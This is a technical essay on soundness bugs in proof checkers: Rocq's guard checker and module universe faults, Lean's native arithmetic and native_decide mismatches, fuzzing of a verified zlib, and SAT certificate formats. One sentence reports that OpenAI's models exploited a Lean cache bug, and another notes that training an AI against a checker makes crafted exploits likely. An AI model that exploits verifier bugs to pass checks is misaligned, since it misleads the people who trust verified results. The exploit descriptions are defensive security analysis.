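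LangSec begins with a definition of valid input, but the only complete definition of a valid recursive function in Rocq is the guard checker's code, so a reviewer has nothing to compare that code with. MetaRocq, which formalizes Rocq's type theory in Rocq and includes a verified type checker, takes the guard checker as a parameter and assumes that it behaves reasonably. Its consistency argument also assumes that all computation terminates. A proof of False would then compute to a final form that starts with a constructor of False, and False has no constructors. Tan and Forster have reimplemented the guard checker in Rocq as a step towards a specification.

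One of the two faults credited to Stérin concerns nested functions. The following definition, reconstructed from the advisory's description, shows the idea. The functions g and h are defined together inside f:

- f(0) = 0 and f(S m) = g(m, 1)
- g(p, 0) = 0 and g(p, S k) = h(S p, k)
- h(p, k) = S(f(p))

The guard checker has to decide whether the call f(p) inside h receives something smaller than f's own argument. When f(S m) calls g, p is m, which is smaller. If g and h always passed p on unchanged, it would still be m when h calls f. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* explains that the code looked only for calls from a function to itself when it tested this. Neither g nor h calls itself, so the test found no changes to p, although g adds one to it on the way to h. The result is

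f(S m) = g(m, 1) = h(S m, 0) = S(f(S m)),

so f(1) equals its own successor. The advisory dates the fault to version 8.20, which came out in 2024. That is also the year of Herbelin's relaxation for nested functions, so the relaxation very probably introduced it.

The other fault arose when a function passed itself as an argument to another function. If the receiving function was an ordinary definition, the checker unfolded it and checked how it used the argument. But if the receiving function was itself recursive, the checker did not follow the calls, according to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint*. Every version before 9.2.0 had this fault, and 9.2.0 fixed both.

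Version 9.2.0 still contained a third fault. For each type, the guard checker uses a "recursive tree", which records where values of the type can contain smaller values. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026), published on 24 August, describes a function that alters this tree by rewriting its argument along an equality between types. A second function inherits the altered tree, and the checker doesn't examine the tree again. The developers then had a proposed fix but had not merged it. The demonstration uses two axioms, but they are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the fault is in the guard checker.

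More permissive rules also need more computation. *Trying to recompute the inductive structure of the main (co)-inductive types* (Herbelin, 2023) would have the guard checker recompute the tree for each function, so that it could accept types whose constructors contain an unevaluated "if". The checker would then have to run part of another program to decide whether a function terminates.

Lean's kernel has no guard checker. For recursion, it accepts only recursors, the functions it generates for each inductive type, and Lean's front end translates users' recursive functions into them. If the translation is wrong, the result is an ill-typed term, which the kernel rejects. This minimal input language makes the two faults credited to Stérin impossible. The drawbacks are that terms are usually longer and that the kernel must generate recursors correctly even for nested types, the part of Lean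 that failed in July.

### Modules and lost constraints

A module in Rocq is a package of definitions, and a module type describes what a module must provide. A functor is a module with a gap that another module fills, so someone can write a library of sorting theorems once for any ordering and then apply it to numbers or words. (Lean's module system controls what one file exposes to another and has no functors.) When someone applies a functor, Rocq's kernel checks the supplied module against the module type and substitutes its contents throughout.

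The difficult part is keeping track of levels, which Rocq calls universes. Rocq usually leaves their values unspecified and collects inequalities such as u < v, which must be satisfiable together. If Rocq loses one of these inequalities, a type can in effect contain itself, and a construction called Hurkens' paradox then produces a proof of False. Every operation on modules must therefore preserve the inequalities.

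Rocq's developers publish a list of its serious bugs, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, which includes several in how it handles modules. Versions 8.2 to 8.4 worked out the inequalities needed to match a module with its type but didn't store them in the compiled file. Enrico Tassi noticed this when he ran coqchk, Rocq's separate checker, on a large mathematical library. Versions 8.11 to 8.18 treated built-in operations as interchangeable with anything when comparing modules.

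A newer fault, found by Gaëtan Gilbert, involves the setting for universe checking. A user may turn the check off inside a module, and it should come back on when the module ends. According to VulnCheck, Rocq restored the general setting but not a second copy kept with the inequalities. Rocq therefore reported that the check was on while the kernel went on accepting contradictory levels. *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (Vasilev, 2026) records that Fedora, a Linux distribution, closed its report on 6 October with packages of Rocq 9.3.0. Like the toy checker that read "260" in two ways, Rocq had two versions of one fact and used the wrong one for the test.

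Modules can also hide an assumption. If a functor copies in a definition written with universe checking off, the copy carries no record that checking was off. The command that lists a theorem's assumptions then reports none, according to VulnCheck, although coqchk rejects the compiled file.

### Forty-nine repaired bugs

For each bug, the developers' list gives the component, the versions affected, whether coqchk shared the fault, who found it, how to exploit it, and how great the risk is. The edition distributed with Coq 8.20 predates the discoveries of 2026. It has six unrepaired bugs and 49 repaired ones, under these headings:

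| Heading | Repaired bugs | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion machines | 19 | In a type with more than 256 constructors, two of them could collide |
| Universes | 7 | Rocq simplified the level Set+2 to Set+1 |
| Typing | 6 | The guard checker miscounted variables |
| Library axioms | 6 | An axiom misdescribed the comparison of floating-point numbers |
| Modules | 5 | Compiled files omitted universe inequalities |
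| Primitive projections | 3 | The guard checker ignored some arguments of projections |
| Other | 3 | A crafted compiled file could run arbitrary code in coqchk |

The guard checker accounts for more of the bugs than the headings suggest, because five of its bugs are spread over three headings. The developers think one of them dates back to version 5.10, the first series with a guard checker. Bruno Barras fixed it in 2008, so it survived for about fourteen years.

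The risk field mostly estimates how likely an honest user is to encounter the bug. The developers call one bug "unrealistic to be exploited by chance". They call another "critical" because it made certain arithmetic wrong on every 32-bit machine. For 14 of the 49 they give no estimate or only a question mark. The entry for one unrepaired bug reads "none (requires crafted .vo file)". Someone checking their own work can reasonably accept that rating. But the same bug may be the most important on the list for someone checking a stranger's file or training an AI model against the checker, because a search for files that the checker accepts doesn't depend on chance.

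The conversion machines, which run programs inside the kernel to check whether two expressions are equal, account for more repaired bugs than any other heading. One machine translated the Rocq names α and __U03b1_ to the same OCaml name, which let someone equate True with False. The two fastest machines, a bytecode interpreter and a compiler, are absent from coqchk. Coq's developers list 16 of the 19 bugs as not affecting coqchk for this or a similar reason, which is good evidence for the minimal-language rule. But coqchk still includes the slower evaluator, because it also has to run programs.

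### Proofs that leave out the computation

Two expressions are definitionally equal if the rules of computation turn both into the same expression. (Lean adds a few rules, among them that any two proofs of one statement are equal.) Type theory then has a conversion rule:

if t has type A, and A and B are definitionally equal, then t has type B.

A proof term doesn't record where its author used this rule. For instance, refl(4) proves both 4 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4, because 2 + 2 computes to 4. The checker receives the statement and refl(4), and has to work out the computation itself. With the definition of addition above, this takes three steps.

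Users exploit this to make proofs very short. Suppose a user writes a program isPrime and proves once that n is prime whenever isPrime(n) = true. The proof that a particular number is prime then consists of this theorem, the number and refl(true). This term is hardly longer than the number, and the kernel checks it by running isPrime. Such proofs by reflection make large case analyses practical.

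If every computation terminates, definitional equality is decidable, because the checker can run both expressions to the end and compare the results. Rocq's guard checker, which keeps out proofs of False, is therefore also meant to ensure that the proof checker always reaches an answer. That may still take longer than the age of the universe, since a short expression can describe an enormous computation.

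### An equality that no program can decide

For Lean, even this guarantee fails in theory. Mario Carneiro proved in *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019) that Lean's definitional equality is undecidable. His proof uses the way Lean justifies recursion that does not simply remove constructors. Given a relation "below", a number is accessible if every number below it is accessible. A function may call itself on anything below its argument if it has a proof that the argument is accessible.

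Now choose a perverse relation in which n + 1 counts as below n. Then 0 is not accessible, because the chain 0, 1, 2, … goes down for ever. But mathematicians constantly reason from assumptions that turn out to be false, and Lean allows it too. So assume a proof h that 0 is accessible. Take any Turing machine M and define, for a number n and a proof a that n is accessible:

- f(n, a) = 0 if M has stopped by step n
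- f(n, a) = f(n + 1, a′) otherwise

Here a′ is the proof, extracted from a, that n + 1 is accessible. Lean's rules let f take a step only if its proof argument visibly begins with a constructor. The assumption h doesn't, but taking h apart and reassembling it gives another proof c of the same statement that does. All proofs of one statement are equal, so h equals c and f can take its step. The same trick works at every later step.

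If M halts, f(0, h) reduces to 0 in finitely many steps, but if M runs forever, the two are not definitionally equal. So a program that decided definitional equality would also decide whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible. The correct Lean proofs, taken as a formal language, belong in the bottom row of the Chomsky hierarchy, where even membership is undecidable.

Lean's kernel deals with this by not attempting the full relation. It never replaces h by c on its own initiative, so it leaves f(0, h) as it stands and reports that it is not equal to 0. For a machine that has already stopped at step 0, this produces a curious pattern:

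| Comparison | Correct answer | Kernel's answer |
|---|---|---|
| f(0, h) and f(0, c) | Equal | Equal |
| f(0, c) and 0 | Equal | Equal |
| f(0, h) and 0 | Equal | Not equal |

The wrong answer does little harm by itself, since the author can supply the middle step. But Lean no longer accepts exactly the language that the theory defines. What it accepts depends on which steps the code tries and in what order, so two careful programmers may write sound kernels that disagree about valid files. Lean kernels cannot fully meet LangSec's rule of equivalent recognizers. The gap can also help an attacker. The cache bug that OpenAI's models exploited in August needed three expressions that behave this way.

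### Writing the steps down

Sassaman and colleagues' LangSec advice is to give the input as little computational power as possible. The designers of Lean and Rocq deliberately gave it a great deal, because this keeps proofs short. A defender could argue that the advice doesn't apply to dependent type theory because definitional equality isn't parsing. Momot and colleagues let a program verify a signature's arithmetic after the parser has finished, and the kernel's computation could be treated the same way.

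That defence settles where the computation belongs, but not how much of it a checker has to do. The checker has to search when it applies the conversion rule only because the proof format was chosen to omit the steps. *Explicit Convertibility Proofs in Pure Type Systems* (van Doorn, Geuvers and Wiedijk, 2013) defines type theories in which every use of the rule includes a proof that the two types are equal. It shows that for a broad family of type theories, the explicit version can type the same things as the usual one. The family doesn't include everything in Lean or Rocq, but the idea applies to them too. The checker only has to confirm that each recorded step follows a rule.

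This fully solves the decidability problem. If the machine M stops after a thousand steps, a proof that f(0, h) = 0 lists them all, including each exchange of one accessibility proof for another. If M runs forever, there is no finite list of steps to give. The checker finishes in either case, and two correct checkers will agree.

A proof that records every step of a computation can be very large. To show that n + n = 2n for a particular n with the addition above, it needs n + 1 steps that unfold the definition and n steps that carry an equality through an S. For n equal to a million, that is about two million entries, where refl needed one. Writing the numbers in binary reduces this to a few dozen steps, since a million has only 20 binary digits. But some computations have no such shortcut. A proof by reflection may run for a billion steps, and at 20 bytes a step the record would take up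 20 gigabytes, more than three times the size of the Mathlib export. The checker would also have to read all of it, which could easily take longer than repeating the computation.

Recording the conversion steps would not protect Rocq from the guard-checker bugs. The function boom needs no conversion step, because its body already has the declared type. A checker for explicit proofs still needs a way to establish that functions terminate. Lean's recursors provide one, so Lean is the better starting point for such a format.

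Intermediate designs are also possible. A proof could record only which definitions to unfold and in what order, so the checker would not have to search but would still have to evaluate. Or a project could use its fast kernel for daily work and, for results that matter, have it write out every conversion step for a much smaller program to check. An error in the fast kernel's evaluator would then produce a record with a bad step, which the small checker would reject. SAT solver certificates and Metamath Zero already use formats that need no search, so the objection to them in type theory is mainly the computing resources they require. Most mathematics could probably be checked this way, because the conversions in ordinary proofs tend to be short. The heaviest proofs by reflection would require too much, and it was for these proofs that Rocq's developers built the evaluators that top their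 list of bugs.

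## Built-in arithmetic and compiled evaluation in Lean

Lean has two shortcuts for heavy computation. Its kernel does arithmetic on natural numbers with machine instructions, and a tactic called native_decide compiles a program, runs it outside the kernel and uses the answer in a proof. Either shortcut adds a second way to evaluate a term. The rules of the logic derive a value from the term's definition, while the shortcut uses whatever the fast code returns. If the two values differ for even one term, someone can prove that the term equals both, and therefore prove False.

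### Why the kernel doesn't count in unary

In Lean's logic the number 3 is S(S(S 0)), a unary numeral that works like a row of tally marks. Lean defines addition and multiplication by rules on these numerals:

- a + 0 = a, and a + S n = S(a + n)
- a × 0 = 0, and a × S n = a × n + a

By these rules 2 + 3 takes four steps:

2 + 3 = S(2 + 2) = S(S(2 + 1)) = S(S(S(2 + 0))) = S(S(S 2)).

A checker takes b + 1 steps to compute a + b. To compute a × b, it needs b + 1 steps for the multiplication rules and b additions of a + 1 steps each, or ab + 2b + 1 steps in total. For 1,000 × 1,000 that is 1,002,001 steps, whereas a processor needs a single multiplication instruction.

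Memory is an even harder limit. In *non-GMP bignums* (2023), Mario Carneiro finds the number 615279405369003338004639155390251008 several times in a Mathlib proof about elliptic curves. Writing it in unary would take about 6 × 10³⁵ successors, more than any computer could store.

According to *Lean4Lean*, Lean 4's kernel stores numbers in binary and has machine code for 15 functions on them, including the four basic operations, remainders and bitwise "and". The kernel uses this code when both arguments evaluate to definite numbers. When an argument is a variable, it uses the function's definition instead.

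An invalid proof in the Lean Kernel Arena exploits a mismatch between a file's rules for the natural numbers and the checker's built-in arithmetic. It is the test mentioned earlier, in which nanoda compared the file's rules with themselves. According to Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, the file's rule for successors always returns the result for zero. With that rule, a + 1 computes to a for a variable a, so a + 1 = a appears to hold for every number. If a is 2, this gives 2 + 1 = 2, which contradicts the built-in code's correct result of 3.

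### The remainder of 1 divided by 0

The opposite fault, a sound definition with wrong machine code, occurred while Lean 4 was still in development. Mathematicians usually leave division by zero undefined, but every function in Lean must return something. Lean defines the remainder of n divided by 0 as n. The C code returned 0 instead. Himmel (2021), in *Contradiction?*, combined the two in one line:

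| Step | Justification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mod 0 = 1 | Library theorem that follows from the definition | 1 |
| 1 mod 0 = 0 | The kernel runs its built-in code | 0 |
| 1 = 0 | The two lines above | False |

The list of axioms was empty because the kernel's built-in arithmetic is not recorded in proofs. Carneiro found the faulty line of C within ten minutes, then found the same mistake in the version for large numbers. Leonardo de Moura fixed the mistake later that day and explained that the native functions are part of the trusted code. He also promised a switch to turn them off.

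This was a wrong check in the sense used earlier, since the bug corrupted no memory. A better grammar for proof files would not have helped, because 1 mod 0 is a valid expression. A second checker would have exposed the bug if it evaluated the expression using the definition of mod, or if its author had remembered Lean's convention for a zero divisor.

The integer version of the remainder function had the same mistake, and Markus Himmel found that dividing a large number by zero could crash Lean. De Moura expected no effect on proofs because the kernel does not call the integer function. It evaluates integer remainders from their definition, which uses operations on natural numbers. Keeping the list of built-in functions short limited the damage in this case.

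### A summary with too few bits

The same type of disagreement can arise outside arithmetic. Lean stores a 64-bit summary with each expression so that it can tell whether the expression contains certain variables without searching through it. The logical definition of "contains a variable" recursively checks every part of the expression, while the fast version reads a few bits of the summary.

Those bits can overflow if an expression is nested deeply enough. Lean tested for this, but after printing an error it continued with a summary of 0, which means "no variables". *Lean4Lean* shows how to exploit this with the levels that keep a type from containing itself. The exploit replaces a variable level u with max(0, u), which has the same value, and repeats this 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times. The result still equals u, but its summary now indicates that it contains no variables. Lean therefore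 treats this expression and the corresponding one for another variable v as equal, and it follows that level 0 equals level 1.

Carneiro found this bug without running any code, while trying to prove that lean4lean handles variables correctly. When the proof failed, he worked backwards from it to an exploit. Testing would probably have missed the bug, because few people write tests with 17 million nested operations.

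The repaired program crashes on overflow, in line with the LangSec rule against silent repairs. Carneiro considers the repair incomplete because one can still prove in Lean's logic that the summary's count always stays below 2²⁰, which is untrue of the real expressions the count is meant to describe. His correctness proof for lean4lean therefore still relies on an assumption he calls unsound.

### Trusting a number library

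For numbers too large for one machine word, Lean normally calls GMP, a widely used C library, so users must trust GMP too. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean's results unsound in corner cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using GMP 6.1.2. A checker that doesn't use GMP would catch such an error.

Besides requiring the newer library, the developers made the kernel reject any number larger than 128 megabytes, or roughly 300 million decimal digits. Users can raise this limit, which is meant to stop a hostile file from using up the machine's memory and to keep the arithmetic in a range where other people have exercised the library well. It applies the idea of a minimal input language to the size of numbers, and hardly any proof written in good faith will reach it.

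Some builds of Lean don't use GMP. Carneiro found that these builds store large numbers differently in memory, and therefore in .olean files. His search for the 36-digit number printed several matches on a system with GMP but failed on Kyle Miller's ARM Mac, because the two builds interpreted the same bytes differently. The text export avoids this problem by writing numbers as digits.

### Running compiled code inside a proof

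Lean's ordinary tactic for proofs by reflection, `decide`, has the kernel run a program that returns true or false, which may take far too long. The tactic `native_decide` uses Lean's compiler instead. According to Lean's documentation, it compiles and runs an expression `e` without free variables, checks that the result is true, and then adds an axiom stating that `e = true`.

The kernel accepts an axiom without proof, so users of native_decide have to trust the compiler, the runtime and any C code that the program calls. They must also trust the program's author, because Lean lets programmers attach a faster implementation to a function without proving that it matches the definition. Someone could define a function that returns false and attach an implementation that returns true. *Lean4Lean* calls the general feature "unsound by design" for this reason and doesn't support it. Mathlib avoids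 it too.

Until February 2026, all proofs by compiled evaluation used one general axiom, ofReduceBool, and the kernel called the compiler when it checked them. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each use would instead add its own axiom, named after the theorem and the tactic. A reader can now see which computations a theorem depends on and click on an axiom's name to reach the tactic that added it. Another checker can verify the rest of the proof without a compiler by treating the computation's result, e = true, as a stated assumption.

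The change makes the advice about reading axiom lists slightly out of date. The Lean Language Reference tells users to expect only three standard axioms, and names Lean.trustCompiler as the sign of native evaluation. Newer proofs that use native evaluation have one or more of the individual axioms instead. The safest check is to look for any axiom outside the standard three.

### An empty slice and a full one

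Compiled code and definitions sometimes disagree by accident. In *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, Irving (2025) converted 2⁶⁴ to a 64-bit number and subtracted 1. The conversion wraps around to 0, and subtracting 1 then wraps around to 18446744073709551615. The kernel computed this value, but the compiled program computed 1, and combining the two results gave a proof of False. Henrik Böving fixed the bug in under five hours.

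The security firm Trail of Bits found a similar fault in Lean's text functions while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from September 2026, uses a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. Let s be a string that contains the words "a truly marvelous proof", and ask for one byte of it at an astronomically large position:

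| Evaluator | Result |
|---|---|
| Kernel, from the definition | The empty string |
| Compiled code | All of s |

The ordinary evaluator proves that the piece is empty, and native_decide adds an axiom from which it follows that the piece is s. Together these imply that the empty string equals a non-empty one. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction, as would its negation. Lean's editor displayed blue check marks beside the theorem.

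The kernel correctly derived a contradiction from a false axiom, as any other correct kernel would have done. This is the first of the three ways to accept a false statement, an inconsistent set of assumptions. The false axiom was visible in the axiom list, where `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` appeared after the three standard entries. Comparator would reject the proof because of this axiom, unless the user had permitted it.

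The developers repaired the function in two stages. About 90 minutes after the report, one of them submitted a fix for a memory-safety problem in the compiled code, and it was merged roughly 90 minutes later. The compiled function still didn't match its definition, and another contributor corrected that within five days. The first repair would have removed the danger in most software, but the second was also necessary for proofs, because any difference between the compiled result and the one given by the definition is a contradiction, even if the compiled result is otherwise harmless. The first version with the complete repair was a release candidate for 4.34.0.

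### Fuzzing a verified program

The Lean runtime manages memory and provides compiled programs with basic operations such as reading files. In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the false Collatz disproof to a small proof of False, tested how far a proof about a Lean program applies to the program that actually runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) reports the experiment.

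Gopinathan tested lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the testing would not give up on code it knew to be verified. He also removed lean-zip's optional links to the C version of zlib. The agent, which was based on Claude, then ran 16 fuzzers. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes.

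The program ran 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours, and four inputs caused crashes. The agent found one memory fault in the runtime and a way to crash the program through its archive parser, but no memory faults in the code generated from lean-zip itself.

The runtime fault was in the function that allocates arrays of bytes. For an array of n bytes it requested n + 24, leaving room for a header. With n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, this sum wraps around:

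(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴).

The runtime therefore allocated 23 bytes, and the file-reading function could then write up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file with that number as its stated compressed size was enough to trigger the overflow. When Gopinathan wrote, every version of Lean 4 to date had the fault, and a fix was awaiting approval.

The other crash used a similar file with a smaller declared size of several exabytes. The parser requested that much memory without checking the declared size against the actual size of the file, and the process ran out of memory. The ordinary unzip program makes this check. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's archive parser. Gopinathan compares this with the C compiler CompCert, where an earlier fuzzing project found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes.

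This is a textbook case for LangSec. A parser that checked the length field against the file before acting on it would have rejected both ZIP files. The bug would still have been in the runtime, but these files could not have triggered it.

Gopinathan's fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code, which is good evidence that the code is memory-safe but weaker evidence that the proofs were valuable. Lean is designed to prevent most memory errors even in unverified programs, and Gopinathan did not fuzz one for comparison. The theorem about compressing and decompressing also does not cover files that the compressor could not have produced, which are what an attacker would send.

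The runtime fault has limited consequences for proof checkers. It doesn't invalidate any theorem, and Gopinathan did not use it to prove False. It would affect a checker written in Lean only if a proof file could make the checker request an array of nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes, which would never happen if the checker read its input in pieces of fixed size. Gopinathan writes that every Lean proof assumes a correct runtime, which is true when Lean's own kernel is the only checker. A proof about a checker's source code would not cover this fault or the reference-count overflow of August 2026, but checking a Lean proof again with nanoda removes most of the dependence on the runtime.

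### Removing, proving or marking fast code

The simplest remedy is to remove the fast code. This is practical for native_decide, since Mathlib does not use it. Removing the kernel's fast arithmetic would require another way to write numbers, because a 36-digit number is far too long to write in unary. Proofs could use binary numerals and apply the rules of addition digit by digit, which would make the kernel simpler but the proofs longer.

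Nobody seems to have measured the cost for Lean. The closest figures are for lean4lean, which *Lean4Lean* compares with the official kernel on one laptop processor:

| Library | Official kernel | lean4lean | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 37.0 seconds | 44.6 seconds | 21% |
| Batteries, the extended standard library | 32.5 seconds | 45.7 seconds | 41% |
| Mathlib, with the other two | 44.5 minutes | 58.8 minutes | 32% |

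Lean4lean also has the built-in number functions, so the slowdown in these figures comes from writing the checker in Lean, not from giving up fast arithmetic. Carneiro attributes the slowdown mainly to Lean's compiler and how it represents data.

A second remedy is to prove that the fast code matches the definition. Lean4lean does part of this. When a file defines addition, the checker confirms that a + 0 equals a and that a + S(n) equals S(a + n). By induction, any definition that passes agrees with ordinary addition on all numbers. The official kernel omits this check. Carneiro calls the omission technically unsound, but exploiting it would require replacing Lean's most basic library, which Lean does not support. The risk is greater for a program that reads exported files, because each file contains its own copy of that library. Comparator therefore compares the file's definitions with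 the trusted ones.

The check on addition takes little work, but it covers only the definition. It would not have caught the wrong remainder in 2021, because the error was in the C code and the definition was correct. To rule out such an error, someone would have to verify the C code and GMP, or write the arithmetic in a language with a verified compiler.

When a proof would take too much work, developers can test instead. Until August 2026, Lean's floating-point numbers had no logical content, so the kernel could not compute with them. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 describe a logical model of these numbers, which the developers compared with the processor's arithmetic on cases from a standard test suite. A new routine for reading decimal numbers passed more than five million tests, though it is much slower in difficult cases. The kernel can now use the model to prove that 0.1 + 0.2 is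 not 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic. Only compiled code uses the processor's arithmetic, so any remaining mismatch with the model could cause a contradiction only through native evaluation, which adds an axiom.

The third remedy, marking, keeps the fast code but records its use in the result. It adds almost no running time and has worked well for native_decide, since anyone could immediately identify the false proof of Fermat's theorem from its axiom list. It relies on someone reading the list, or on a tool like Comparator checking it automatically. Marking would be much less useful for the kernel's arithmetic, because so many proofs use numbers that the warning would appear almost everywhere and readers would soon ignore it.

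## SAT solver certificates and the gain from a simpler proof language

Proofs in Lean and Rocq leave out computations, so the kernel has to repeat them. Designers of certificates for SAT solvers have instead put more detail in the proof, and their current format lists every clause that the checker should look at.

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. Engineers use these solvers to check hardware and software, for instance by writing a formula that can be made true exactly when some input triggers a bug. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. If the solver finds values that work, anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. If it answers "unsatisfiable", there are no values to check, and solvers are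 complicated programs that sometimes make mistakes. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020), the field's main contest has therefore required proofs in its tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013.

### Two rules on four clauses

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example. The usual file format, DIMACS, writes the variables x and y as 1 and 2, marks negation with a minus sign and ends each clause with 0:

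| Number | Clause | In the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ∨ y | 1 2 0 |
| 2 | x ∨ ¬y | 1 -2 0 |
| 3 | ¬x ∨ y | -1 2 0 |
| 4 | ¬x ∨ ¬y | -1 -2 0 |

Each clause rules out one of the four possible assignments, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

Proofs of unsatisfiability rely on unit propagation. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. The checker repeats this step until nothing more follows or it reaches a conflict, which is a clause whose literals are all false. Under the reverse unit propagation (RUP) rule, a proof may add a clause if assuming all its literals are false leads to a conflict by unit propagation.

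The proof first adds the clause x. If x is false, clause 1 forces y to be true, and then clause 2 is false. Next it adds the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. The new clause makes x true, clause 3 forces y, and clause 4 is false. In the DRAT format, the standard for many years, the complete proof is two lines, "1 0" and "0". Solvers can write such proofs easily by logging each clause they learn, because every clause learned during an ordinary search satisfies RUP.

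Some solver techniques add clauses that don't follow from the formula but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The RAT rule (resolution asymmetric tautology) covers these. Suppose the formula contains only clauses 1 and 3. It is true whenever y is true, whatever the value of x, so the clause x doesn't follow from it. To add x by RAT, the checker finds every clause that contains ¬x, which is only clause 3. It removes ¬x from that clause and joins the rest to the new clause, which gives x ∨ y. This passes the RUP test because clause 1 is false when x and y are both false. Adding x is safe because any assignment that satisfies the formula with x false must have y true. Changing x to true could only make clause 3 false, and y keeps that clause true.

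Whether a RAT step is valid also depends on which clauses are absent. If clause 4 is present, the only satisfying assignment has x false and y true, so adding x would make the formula unsatisfiable. The checker would also have to test x ∨ ¬y, and that test would fail. A DRAT proof can delete clauses, using lines that begin with "d". Solvers do this mainly to speed up checking, but a deletion can also determine whether a later RAT step is valid.

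### Deletions that the checkers ignored

*Two Flavors of DRAT* (Rebola-Pardo and Biere, 2019) describes how the common DRAT checkers differed from the published definition in handling deletions. Under the definition, every deletion takes effect, but the checkers skipped a deletion if the clause was a unit clause at that point, with one true literal and all others false.

They did this for speed. A checker keeps a stack of the literals known to be true and adds to it as it reads the proof. It then works backwards from the empty clause, checks only the steps that contributed to it, and removes literals from the top of the stack as it goes. Deleting a unit clause can take a literal out of the middle of the stack, together with others that depended on it. The data structures that checkers had borrowed from SAT solvers did not support this.

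Rebola-Pardo and Biere give two examples, both for the formula that contains all eight possible clauses over x, y and z. In one, the proof derives x, adds w ∨ ¬x for a new variable w, deletes that clause and then adds ¬w ∨ ¬x. This proof is correct by the definition, because no clause contains w after the deletion. But since x is true, w ∨ ¬x is a unit clause, so the checkers keep it and reject the next step. In the other example, the proof deletes x and then takes steps that need it. This proof is incorrect by the definition, but the checkers accept it because they do not delete x.

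This sounds alarming for a proof checker, but it does not let a satisfiable formula through. Let F be the formula, π the submitted proof and Φ any change that a checker makes to the proof before checking it. Rebola-Pardo and Biere observe that

if Φ(π) is a correct refutation of F, then F is unsatisfiable.

Skipping deletions is one such change. The user wants to know whether F is unsatisfiable, and a correct refutation establishes this even if it isn't the one the solver wrote. A checker can therefore break the LangSec rule against repairing input and remain sound, as long as it repairs only the proof and checks the repaired version. Repairing F would be unsound, because a refutation of a different formula doesn't prove that F is unsatisfiable.

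The mismatch caused practical problems. Rebola-Pardo and Biere ran the checker DRAT-trim on proofs from the solvers in the 2017 SAT Competition. It accepted 1,857 proofs, but ignored at least one deletion in 1,774 of them and more than a thousand deletions in 814. They could not tell how often this changed a verdict. A developer whose proof failed had no easy way to find out whether the problem was in the solver, the checker or the difference between the two definitions. When the checker accepted a proof, it could produce a second proof for a more trustworthy program to confirm, but there was no comparable way to confirm a rejection.

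The checkers also departed from the published definition by counting copies of a clause, but this was an improvement. A solver often adds a temporary clause and deletes it later. If the formula already contained the same clause, deleting the temporary copy under the published definition would remove the original as well.

*Frying the Egg Roasting the Chicken* (2020) explains why skipping deletions worked so well. Many solvers wrote unit deletions into their proofs by mistake, so checkers that ignored them reproduced what the solvers had actually done. Fixing only the solvers or only the checkers could therefore make matters worse. Altmanninger's *A Tiny Tweak to Proof Generation in MiniSat-based SAT Solvers* (2019) addressed both with a change to the solvers' output and a new checker for DRAT as originally defined. The 2018 version of DRAT-trim still ignored the deletions but printed a warning,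 and users could make it stop when the warning appeared.

### Text or binary

In 2014, a few solvers in the competition produced proofs of more than 100 gigabytes. The organisers then allowed a binary version of DRAT, which is about a third of the size according to *DRAT-trim*, the checker's web page. The binary version encodes a positive literal n as 2n and a negative literal −n as 2n + 1, with seven bits of the number in each byte. Every entry begins with "a" for an addition or "d" for a deletion.

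Neither the text format nor the binary format has an identifying header, so DRAT-trim guesses the format from the first bytes of the file. In the 2018 source code, *drat trim*, the program treats a file as binary unless its first two bytes are both characters it expects in text: a digit, a minus sign, a space, a carriage return, "d", or "c" for a comment. It then reads up to ten more bytes, but these can change the result only if the file begins with a comment.

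DRAT-trim can mistake a binary proof for text, or a text proof for binary. A binary proof that begins with "a" causes no trouble, but one that begins with "d" can, because "d" is also valid in text. If the proof starts by deleting a clause whose first literal is 24, the next byte is 48, which is the code for the digit 0, and DRAT-trim treats the file as text. A text proof that consists of the single line "0" has a newline as its second character. DRAT-trim's list of text characters doesn't include newlines, so it switches to binary, reports a wrong prefix and stops with exit status 0, which is reserved for success according to a comment in the code.

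There seem to be no published reports of a proof being misread in this way. Rebola-Pardo and Biere's theorem implies that a misread proof might be wrongly rejected but could not make the checker verify a satisfiable formula, although a script that checked only the exit status could still report the wrong result. The 2018 version only let users force the binary format, but the 2024 version, described in a Debian manual (2026), lets them specify either format. A format header would have been simpler and would have followed the LangSec advice to define exactly what a program accepts.

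### Hints instead of search

To check one DRAT step, a program may have to propagate thousands of literals, and each time it has to find the clauses that have become unit. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced a format called LRAT that lists these clauses in the proof. The example now looks like this:

| Step | DRAT | LRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Add x | 1 0 | 5 1 0 1 2 0 |
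| Add the empty clause | 0 | 6 0 5 3 4 0 |

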